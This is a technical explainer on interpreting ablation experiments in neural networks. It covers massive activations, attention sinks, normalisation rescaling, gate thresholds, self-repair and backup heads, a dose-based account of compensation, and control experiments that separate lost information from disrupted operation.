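An attention head compares a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each available position, the key, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. It computes both vectors from the residual stream after normalisation, which divides the stream's vector by its length.

When a token has massive activations, they account for nearly all of its vector's length. Normalisation therefore shrinks the other values almost to nothing, which leaves nearly the same vector in every text. Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on the word. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that 99.65% of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary develop them if they come first in a text.

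Because the vector is nearly constant, its key is too, and many heads learn queries that match it. These heads give most of their attention to that one token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The sink adds almost the same vector to the head's output for every position and every text, so it works like a constant offset. Zeroing the massive activations removes that offset from many heads in many layers and shifts their attention to other tokens.

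An intervention on a newer model supports the link from massive activations to attention sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports that clamping three of the entries with massive activations in Llama-3-8B made the attention sink disappear. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which use a different form of normalisation, other parts of the network produced the sink.

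Training experiments support this. The 2024 study trained a version of GPT-2 in which each attention head had its own learnable constants to attend to. This version performed as well as the standard one but never developed massive activations, presumably because the constants made them unnecessary.

Something similar happens in image models with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. "Vision Transformers Need Registers" suggested that they gather information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced all the register activations at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models, so the models didn't need image-specific information in the registers to classify the images.

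### Not every model collapses

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models and found that zeroing massive activations is sometimes almost harmless. They took the means from one collection of text and measured perplexity on others, with separate means for first tokens and later ones. These are some of the results on WikiText:

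| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Mistral's perplexity of 26 million is itself a warning sign. Spreading probability evenly over its vocabulary would have given a perplexity of only about 33,000, so the model was concentrating its probability on wrong tokens.

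Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. Zeroing tended to do slightly more harm in models whose massive activations appear suddenly, stay level through the middle layers and vanish suddenly near the end, but Gemma-7B was an exception. A researcher can't tell from the size of an activation whether zeroing it is safe.

More recent work also finds that massive activations can be reduced without removing attention sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied their design. With the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818, the sink score (a measure of how common sinks are) was 46.0%, and perplexity was 10.1. Normalising the output of each block as well as its input cut the largest activation to 520 but left the sink score at 44.7%, and perplexity improved slightly to 9.8.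 Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink score to 61.0%, with a perplexity of 10.0. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another training change that suppressed massive activations while sinks persisted.

So models can learn language equally well without massive activations, and can form attention sinks without them. Yet deleting these activations from a model that developed them during training may make its performance collapse. The collapse reflects how that particular network learned to compute, and doesn't establish that the capability itself requires those values.

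The values a model normally uses may not be the best ones for performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to a single layer. It reports that making the affected token's vector less rigid improved performance on tasks such as mathematics and following instructions, in some cases without further training.

### Normalisation rescales everything else

In the earlier example with (3, 4), removing one entry made normalisation change the other slightly. With massive activations the shift is enormous.

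LLaMA2-7B keeps a vector $h$ of 4,096 entries at each position. Apart from some learned scaling, its normalisation computes

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{4096}\ \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} = \frac{64\,h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the vector. Suppose that two entries are 2,557 and −1,507 and that the others have a typical size of 0.5. The length is then about 2,968, and an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.011. If we zero the two large entries, the length falls to about 32, and the same entry becomes 1.0.

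After the ablation, every ordinary entry at that position is 93 times larger than what later components normally receive. The attention heads therefore get more information about the first token, because details that normalisation had always suppressed now reach them at full strength, in place of the near-constant vector they received during training.

A replacement that adds a very large value makes the vector at that position longer, so normalisation shrinks everything that other components wrote there. If the model then fails a task, the cause may be that the task needed information from those other components, which the researcher did not change.

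### Gates pushed across their thresholds

Each hidden unit in an MLP has a gate, a function that lets a signal through when the unit's input is high enough and mostly blocks it otherwise. The input is $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the normalised residual stream, $w$ is the unit's weights and $b$ is a fixed bias. Part of $x$ is the same in nearly all text. If $w$ points away from that shared part, the shared part lowers the input and keeps the gate closed.

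Suppose the shared part contributes −1.5 to a gate's input and the current text contributes +0.5. The total is −1, so the gate is off. If we remove half of the shared part, the total is −0.25 and the gate stays off. If we remove all of it, the total is +0.5 and the gate turns on. Since the shared part lowers the input to many gates, removing all of it turns on many of them at once, on text where they would normally be off.

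Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found this arrangement in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the shared part of the residual stream accounted for most of the resting inhibition in more than 99.9% of the gates and contributed about 50 times as much as the explicit biases.

To test whether the model relies on this, Tuomi calculated the average direction of the residual stream at a layer and removed the stream's projection on it, which is the part of each vector that lies along that direction. The control subtracted an equally large amount along a random direction. The table gives the KL divergence between the altered model's prediction for the next token and the intact model's, as medians over 39 documents:

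| Change to the residual stream | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the projection removed | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| All of the projection removed | 1.43 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Equal amount removed along a random direction | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

Removing the shared direction changed the predictions between 11 and 71 times as much as the control did. Removing half of the projection did only 3–13% as much damage as removing all of it, which is what we would expect if many gates cross their thresholds together. At layer 10, removing the direction raised the share of strongly active gates from about 1% to nearly 10%, while the control hardly changed it.

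Removing the projection also shortens the vector, so normalisation amplifies everything else. To measure this effect, Tuomi moved the projection at layer 10 to a random direction instead of deleting it, which kept the length about the same. The KL divergence was 0.48, close to the 0.52 for deletion, so rescaling explains little of the damage. Moving the projection to the average direction from layer 18, which is nearly parallel to the original, gave a divergence of only 0.004, so the gates need this direction.

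The experiment doesn't completely rule out lost information, because the projection isn't perfectly constant. At layer 8, for example, it varies by about 12% around its average, and removing the projection deletes that variation too. Holding the projection at its average would remove only the variation, as replacing massive activations with their means did.

The effect also occurs in models other than Phi-2. Removing the shared direction at one layer gave a divergence of 3.60 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.59 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the arrangement was absent from the OPT models, where a bias in the normalisation step cancels the shared part before it reaches the gates.

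Damage of this kind can look selective. In another test on Phi-2, removing the shared direction raised the loss by 0.94 at positions where the model was uncertain about the next token, but by only 0.04 where it was nearly sure. The loss also rose more at function words, such as "of", than at content words. An easy task may therefore survive an ablation that makes an open-ended task fail, because the model's top choice of token has a larger lead over the alternatives. A researcher who compared the two tasks might mistake this difference for a loss of information specific to the open-ended one.

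### Values that never occur together

An ablation can also disrupt a network while keeping every value in its usual range. Suppose components P and Q each write +1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural, and the two cases are equally common. The task doesn't depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, but a later gate turns on if P − Q is greater than 1.5, and its output ruins the answer. P − Q is always 0 on normal inputs, so the gate never turns on.

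| Replacement | P − Q | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Mean value for P | +1 or −1 | 100% |
| Value from a random other input for P | 0, +2 or −2 | 75% |
| Values from the same other input for P and Q | 0 | 100% |

Replacing P with its value from another input makes P +1 and Q −1 a quarter of the time, and the task fails even though it doesn't depend on whether the subject was singular. The opposite happened in Task C, where replacing with the mean hurt performance and values from other inputs were harmless, so neither replacement is always safe.

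Such combinations are hard to avoid. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant and colleagues, proves this for a simple case. Suppose an activation has two entries and its natural values fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues extend the argument to other shapes. If researchers patch enough pairs of inputs, some combinations will fall outside the natural region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, the possible values of one entry don't depend on the others, which is rarely true of neurons in a real network.

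### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An activation that leaves its natural region doesn't always cause trouble. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. In symbols, if $\psi$ is everything the network does after the intervention, a change $v$ is harmless when

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$$

for every natural activation $x$ under consideration. For example, if later components use only an entry's sign, it doesn't matter whether the entry is 3 or 300.

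A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, such as the dormant ones described earlier or the gate that reads P − Q. In Grant and colleagues' example, a small network assigns inputs to class A or class B, and a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the activations of class B inputs. All of these inputs switch to class A as predicted, but for half of them the switch comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

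A harmful change can also have no visible effect on one set of prompts but flip the answer in a context the researcher didn't test. Whether a change counts as harmful depends on the claim the researcher is making. If two changes in an early layer cancel out before the output, they don't affect a claim about the network's answers, but they could mislead someone studying the layers in between.

Grant and colleagues found that common interventions push activations off their natural distribution. They measured the distance between each natural vector and its altered version, as well as the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn the whole set of natural vectors into the set of altered ones. All three methods they tested, including one that trains a direction for patching, moved activations further than natural variation did.

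Distance alone can't separate harmless changes from pernicious ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested this with its planted pathways, where the correct classification of each intervention is known. It considered only interventions that produced the predicted answer, and measured how well various tests identified those that worked through a planted pathway. The table gives the probability that a test ranks one of these interventions above a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each range covers four models and two tasks.

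| Test | Pathway pushes neurons outside their normal ranges | Only the combination of values is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of holding later neurons within their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after first moving later activity towards similar natural activity | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often did worse than guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* suggests that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. In a small artificial network, a distance threshold that caught 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged about 95% of the harmless ones. A test that held later neurons within their normal ranges flagged none of the harmless cases.

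Abnormal combinations are still hard to detect. The tests on later layers worked well for some models and tasks, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, none of the tests was reliably better than guessing.

These tests don't apply directly to a collapse, because they compare the altered run with natural runs that gave the same answer, and a collapsed model may not give a comparable answer. Researchers could adapt them by holding later neurons within their normal ranges after an ablation and checking whether the capability returns. They would have to compute the ranges from all inputs together, since using only inputs with the correct answer could leak that answer to the model. If performance recovered, the information the task needed was probably still available, and the collapse probably came from neurons leaving their normal ranges. If it didn't, the cause would remain unclear, because the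 combination of values could still be abnormal even with each neuron in its normal range.

### Whether an intervention has to look natural

It would be too strict to allow only interventions that keep a network in states it reaches on its own, because some experiments are meant to break the normal relationships between its variables. For example, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, defines a hard intervention as one that overrides whatever normally sets a variable and fixes it at a constant.

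Components P and Q show why this can be necessary. They always agree on natural inputs, so researchers can't tell from ordinary text which of them a later component reads. To find out, they have to set P and Q to different values, a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues also note that one might deliberately push an activation in a direction that seems to have no effect, to check that it has none.

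An unedited input can sometimes produce the same state as an intervention. Tuomi gave Phi-2 a single repeated token. This made the normalisation step divide by a number 8 to 15 times larger than usual, which shrank the shared direction from 7.1 to 1.0 at layer 24. The share of active gates there rose from 8.7% to 79.1%. So the release of the gates isn't an artefact of editing activations. But it does need a very unusual input, since text drawn at random from only four different tokens restored normal operation.

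How natural an intervention needs to be depends on what it is meant to establish. Setting massive activations to zero is fine for testing whether a trained model can run without them. This matters to engineers who want to store activations in fewer bits, because such large values are difficult to compress. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* accepts that abnormal activity may not matter if the claim is only that changing a direction is enough to control the output.

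The argument from collapse is meant to show which information the model uses when nobody interferes with it. An unnatural intervention can support that claim only if the disturbance itself didn't cause the failure. LLaMA2-13B collapsed when its massive activations were set to zero, but lost only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy when they were set to their means. If it had collapsed in both cases, lost information would have been a plausible explanation. Since it didn't, the collapse under zeros is no evidence that the model used the information in those values.

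## Why performance can survive when information is lost

When performance holds up after an ablation, researchers often reason the other way:

1. The replacement removes the information that the component carried about the input.
2. Performance stays the same.
3. Therefore, the capability does not depend on the information in the component.

A model can still perform well after losing information that it normally uses. Its performance shows only that it can manage without the information. In the same way, someone who usually takes the train to work may get there by bus when the train is cancelled.

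At least four situations produce the same result:

- The model doesn't use the information.
- Another component carries a copy of it.
- Later components respond to the ablation in a way that offsets the loss, which researchers call self-repair.
- The task doesn't require the information on the inputs tested.

Finally, the test may be too weak to reveal the loss. Suppose one component in a model that classifies reviews detects negation, as in "not good". If every negative review in the test set also contains a word like "awful", the model can classify them all without that component. Its accuracy might be much lower on reviews where only the negation reveals the opinion. A score near its floor or ceiling can also hide damage. Similarly, a model trained to reason through intermediate latent tokens may sometimes answer straight from the question without using them.

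If a model still does better than guessing after freezing or ablation, the information behind its correct answers must have reached the output by another route, because later components can't create information about the input.

### Two copies of the same bit

Suppose inputs fall into two equally common classes, and components J and K each write +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A later component predicts the class from the sign of their summed outputs, and picks a class at random if the sum is 0.

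| Replacement | J + K | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 or −2 | 100% |
| Mean for J | +1 or −1 | 100% |
| Mean for K | +1 or −1 | 100% |
| Means for both | 0 | 50% |
| Opposite class's value for J | 0 | 50% |
| Opposite class's values for both | −2 or +2, reversed | 0% |

Ablating both J and K lowers accuracy by 50 points, to chance, but ablating either one alone doesn't lower it at all. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would therefore conclude that the model needs neither. The difference between the joint drop and the sum of the separate drops, here 50 points, measures how far each component can compensate for the loss of the other.

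Patching can reveal the redundancy without ablating both J and K. Replacing J's value with the one for the opposite class lowers accuracy to 50%, because J's false signal cancels K's true one. This shows that the later component uses J, which the mean ablation did not show. If the later component gave K twice as much weight as J, the patch would leave accuracy at 100% but still reduce the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

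*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares the effects of ablating attention heads together and separately in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. It zeroes each of the 15 possible pairs among six heads. Three of these heads write outputs that point in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Similar outputs suggest that the heads are redundant, but testing whether one can compensate for the loss of another requires ablating them together.

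### Why joint ablation is harder to interpret

A joint ablation moves the network further from its normal state than a single one does, so it is more likely to cause general disruption, which can look just like redundancy. Suppose two components each write a constant 5, so neither carries any information, and a later mechanism works only if their total is at least 4. Zeroing either one leaves 5, which is enough, but zeroing both leaves 0, and the mechanism fails.

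The shared direction in Phi-2 behaved similarly, since removing all of it did far more than twice as much damage as removing half. So if removing two parts together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, that does not prove they hold redundant information. Replacing values with their means would distinguish the two toy examples, because it reduces accuracy to chance when applied to J and K but changes nothing when applied to the two constants.

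Another difficulty is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. If three heads carry the same information, ablating any two may not reduce performance, so even testing every pair could miss them.

### Finding a backup

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid searching every combination of components by starting from those that researchers already suspect. They ablate the suspected set and look for other components that then become more important. Each candidate's score is how much more its ablation changes the model's predictions when the suspected set is removed than when it is intact.

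In the task with John and Mary, ablating all three of GPT-2's main name mover heads reduced the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are gone, and their direct contribution to the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

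The score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single heads in the intact model cannot distinguish certain heads. For example, one head might write the answer only when the name movers are inactive, while another never writes anything. Both write 0 on every normal input, and ablating either changes nothing. Removing the name movers reveals the difference, because the first head then writes the answer.

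To check that the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers and not to disturbance in general, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the predictions. When they removed these sets instead, the method ranked backups above other heads only about 40% of the time, which is no better than chance.

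Freezing provided a more direct test. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the backups at their values from the intact model. The backups still contributed as usual but could not contribute more, and the lead fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90, while holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with large variation between runs.

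A search for a backup can also find nothing. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies circuits that handle animacy in four models, then removes each circuit's connections and repeats the search on what remains. The new circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour. The paper interprets this as evidence against a compact backup, but not against one spread over many more connections. The search could also miss a backup that shares an essential early connection with the original circuit, because removing the circuit would disable both.

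### From the Hydra effect to self-repair

The study that first described the name movers also reported their backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, on 1,209 factual-recall prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when everything else keeps its original value. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response.

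When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the model's output, even though an ablation can also harm later layers that rely on the ablated one.

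They also found that some late MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model never had dropout, so dropout, the cause proposed by an earlier hypothesis, can't be necessary for such compensation.

In reduced erasure, a later component stops cancelling the ablated component's output, whereas a backup replaces that output. Suppose component A adds 1 to the right answer's lead, and a later component subtracts 0.7 times whatever A adds, leaving a net lead of 0.3. Replacing A's output with its mean, 0, also stops the subtraction, so the lead falls by only 0.3 although A's direct effect was 1. The lead is now 0, so the model can only guess, even though the small drop makes A look unimportant.

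If another route adds 0.5 to the correct answer's lead, erasing the information lowers the lead from 0.8 to 0.5, and the other route keeps every answer correct. Erasing less of the information would only make the lead fall less.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

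Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than compensated for the loss, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the recovery came from normalisation, which amplifies the rest of the residual stream when an ablation shortens the stream's vector. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head makes normalisation multiply the rest by 1.02. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the head.

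Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also looked at the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Zero ablation caused amplification on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%.

Another part of the compensation came from small groups of neurons that erased less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the single most responsive of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that responded most varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

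Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". They suggested that some of it may be a side effect of pushing models into unusual states. For the rest, they tentatively proposed that many components read a partial answer from the residual stream and add whatever is still missing. If one head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head can act on it. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names, which supports this explanation. But models didn't seem to compensate at all for the loss of some kinds of head.

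### Putting ablations on one scale

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disagrees that self-repair needs several explanations. Its argument uses the scale mentioned earlier, where a component's own value is +1 and its value on a contrasting prompt is −1. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values, and let $D$ be the value on the contrasting prompt minus the value on the current one. A replacement $v$ then has the dose

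$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{D}$$

A dose of 0 means the component favours neither prompt. Suppose a component takes the values 5 and 1 on one pair of prompts and 1.2 and 0.8 on another, with the higher value on the current prompt in each pair. Its mean over all four prompts is 2.

| Replacement | Dose for the pair 5 and 1 | Dose for the pair 1.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | −1.5 | −5 |
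| Mean | −0.5 | +5 |
| Higher value from the other pair | −0.9 | +20 |
| Value from the contrasting prompt | −1 | −1 |

The same ablation therefore gives different prompts different doses, which the researcher does not choose. When both kinds of prompt are equally common, mean ablation has an average dose of 0, but the dose for a single pair can be large if its two values are close together. In the paper's data, doses from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1. The dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for one name mover head in GPT-2 and on 40% for another.

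The dose measures how strongly a replacement signals one member of a pair over the other, relative to the normal difference between them. A replacement can therefore have a large dose without being an abnormal value. In the table, the mean of 2 has a dose of +5 for the second pair, but it lies well within the component's range across all the prompts.

### A linear law for compensation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether short factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. Each model had a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the other statement in the pair removed 53–57% of the right answers' lead over the wrong ones.

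They then set the core to various doses and measured how much other directions contributed to the verdict. Each direction was either a single neuron or a similar unit defined by the model's weights. To measure its contribution, they gave it the value it would have on the contrasting statement, with the core disturbed to match, and recorded how much the right answer's lead fell. Their law states that this contribution changes in a straight line with the dose:

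$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of direction $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is its contribution when the core favours neither answer, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A direction is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it opposes the core's signal, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

For one neuron in Mistral, $\text{own}_r$ is about −0.39 and $\gamma_r$ about −0.40. In the intact model, where the dose is +1, the law gives a contribution of −0.79, so the neuron works against the right answer. Under the law, this opposition shrinks linearly as the dose falls, to −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about zero at −1. On this account, ablation weakens an opposition that was already present in the intact model, although a researcher who saw only the intact and ablated models might think that the neuron had begun to compensate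 for the ablation.

The paper examines 81 directions that the core could influence, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The paper describes all 68 as following the law, but its criterion tested only whether a direction responded to the core, not whether the response was linear.

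To test whether the relationship was a straight line, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict contributions at the held-out doses of +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions accounted for much of the variation, with an R-squared of 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.80 for Gemma and 0.65 for Mistral. (An R-squared of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average.) The researchers let $\text{own}_r$ differ between true and false statements in these fits. When they used a single value for both, the R-squared for Mistral fell to −0.41.

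The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so many smooth curves would pass the same test. A quadratic curve through the three fitted doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error, after scaling for measurement uncertainty. The curvature was small but measurable. Beyond −1 the responses level off, and the paper claims the law only between −1 and +1.

The slopes seem to reflect something present in the network before any intervention. They tended to be larger in magnitude when the core's output weights lined up with the direction's input weights, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Calculating this alignment doesn't require running any prompts, but we can't tell from it whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay.

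### One mechanism or several

The linear law could explain some of the noise that earlier studies found. Resample ablation gives each draw a different dose. In the paper, these doses had a variance of 1.35 to 2.48 when the replacements came from the same task. With a slope of −0.40, that would make a direction's contribution vary by about 0.5 to 0.6 from draw to draw, while the average change from removing the core's signal would be only 0.4.

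But the law doesn't remove the need for other explanations, most clearly normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the changes in three neurons, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Those experiments, though, swapped the core's value for one nearer to, or beyond, its value on the opposite statement, which need not shorten the residual stream's vector as deletion does. According to the paper, normalisation still matters for deletions, the intervention Rushing and Nanda studied.

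The two studies also used different inputs. The dose scale needs a contrasting prompt, which ordinary text doesn't have. The true-or-false experiments therefore can't show that the same law holds across the range of text in the 2024 study, where different neurons responded on different prompts.

A test on GPT-2's name mover circuit gives the law some support outside the original task. The researchers applied doses to two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. The seven heads that followed the law were all counterweights. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head that other researchers had already found to suppress names the model was about to predict.

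An eighth head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the suppressing head. This suggests that the curve came from an interaction between the two heads, though the evidence is weaker than a successful prediction would be because the researchers chose the correction after seeing the exception.

It remains unclear whether some backups switch on when other components fail, as in the proof by Gong and colleagues. Such a backup's contribution would stay flat as the signal weakened, then rise once the weakening passed some threshold. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* doesn't rule this out. The known backups already contributed 0.57 to the lead in the intact model, so as a group they weren't fully dormant. The last two of the ten heads, both known backups, barely responded at any dose between +1 and −1. But the third name mover was still free to respond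 during that test, and it may have supplied enough of the signal to keep a switch from turning on.

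## Controls that separate lost information from a changed operating regime

An ablation that breaks a capability may only have disturbed the network, and one that does no harm may have left a backup in place. To narrow down the explanations, researchers run a second intervention that shares some features of the first and differs in one. These are the main ones:

| Control | Held fixed | Varied | Explanation it can rule out |
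|---|---|---|---|
| Write the original value back | The value itself | Whether the code intervenes | The code disturbs the network by itself |
| Write the mean instead of zero | The loss of variation between inputs | The constant part | The task needed only an offset |
| Make a random change of equal size, or draw from the same distribution | The component, and the size or distribution | The direction, or the input behind the value | Any such change at this place would do the harm |
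| Use another input's value | The component, and the use of an ordinary but foreign value | Whether the two inputs share the information under test | Any foreign value would do the harm |
| Ablate equally much elsewhere | The size or number of components | Which components | Any ablation this large would do the harm |
| Use a graded series of strengths | The component and the direction of change | The strength | The effect exists only at one extreme setting |
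| Inject the correct value | The rest of the disturbance | Whether the information is present | The network can no longer use the information |
| Test an unrelated task | The ablation | The task | The ablation damages everything |

A matched control has the same size, scale or distribution as the main intervention but does not target the information under test. A positive control uses a case where the information is known to matter, so a working test should find an effect. Without a positive control, a null result may mean only that the test is too weak.

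Graded series are easy to misread because a task can fail before any information is lost. In the earlier toy example, a component writes 11 or 9, and Task B requires a value between 8 and 12 but doesn't use the class information. If we move the value 20% of the way to zero, 11 becomes 8.8 and 9 becomes 7.2, so Task B fails on half of the inputs. At 30%, it fails on all of them, even though the value still identifies the class perfectly at every step before the last. The dose scale has the same problem, since a weakened signal still carries the information. To remove information gradually, a researcher can instead substitute another input's value on a growing share of runs. If the share is $p$, accuracy on Task A is $1 - p/2$, which falls linearly from 100% to 50%.

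Injecting the correct value can separate the two causes in the same example. Suppose we zero the component and then add back only the class signal, so it writes +1 or −1. Task A still fails, so restoring the information isn't enough without the offset. If we replace the component with its mean and then add the class signal, Task A recovers.

### Ablating the right thing

Writing the original value back should change nothing. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, this check left every prediction the same, with a KL divergence of 0.0000008. The check can catch code that changes the network by accident, but it can't show that the code targets the right component.

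Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an example of this problem in existing code that was meant to zero one attention head in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed a slice of the mixed result instead of one head's output.

Suppose two heads write 1 and 2, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (3, −1). Zeroing the first head before the mixing gives (2, −2). Zeroing the first entry after the mixing gives (0, −1) and removes only part of each head's contribution.

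Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which GPT-2 reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. For each of the model's 144 heads, Huang measured how much each version of the ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.057, and no head was in the top five of both. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and again the top fives didn't overlap.

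The misplaced version never ablates a head, so it isn't a valid alternative method. Writing the original values back would not have exposed the error, because doing that changes nothing in the wrong place either. Huang's code instead checks that, before the mixing, the ablation sets the chosen head's values to zero and leaves all the others unchanged.

### Changes of equal size

Replacing a component's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ is the same as adding the change $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$. The MambaVision study compares this with a size-matched null, which adds the entries of $\Delta$ in a shuffled order. For example, if $x$ is (3, 1) and $\bar{x}$ is (1, 1), then $\Delta$ is (−2, 0). Mean ablation gives (1, 1), while adding the shuffled change, (0, −2), gives (3, −1). Both move the output by a distance of 2 at the same place in the network, but only mean ablation moves it to the mean.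 A second null keeps the entries of $\Delta$ in order and randomly flips the signs of about half of them.

MambaVision is an image classifier whose later stages combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image in sequence and adapt their calculation to the image. The study defines the content effect as the damage from mean ablation minus the damage from the shuffled null. In the smallest model, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The content effect averaged −0.016 points over the 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016.

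Ablating one block reduced performance by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block, so it would count as the most important in a standard analysis. But the shuffled null at the same place reduced performance by 1.29 points, so the ablation result alone doesn't support that conclusion.

To check that the method can detect content, the study also tested two image classifiers that have attention blocks but no Mamba blocks. Mean ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the null in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. The test doesn't always give zero, so that can't explain the near-zero result in MambaVision.

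But blocks in these two models also do more damage when ablated, which leaves more room for a difference. The study therefore divides the typical size of the content effects by the typical damage, after correcting for noise. This gives 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision model, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. On this measure, content matters about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T. MambaVision differs mainly in that losing any single block does it little harm.

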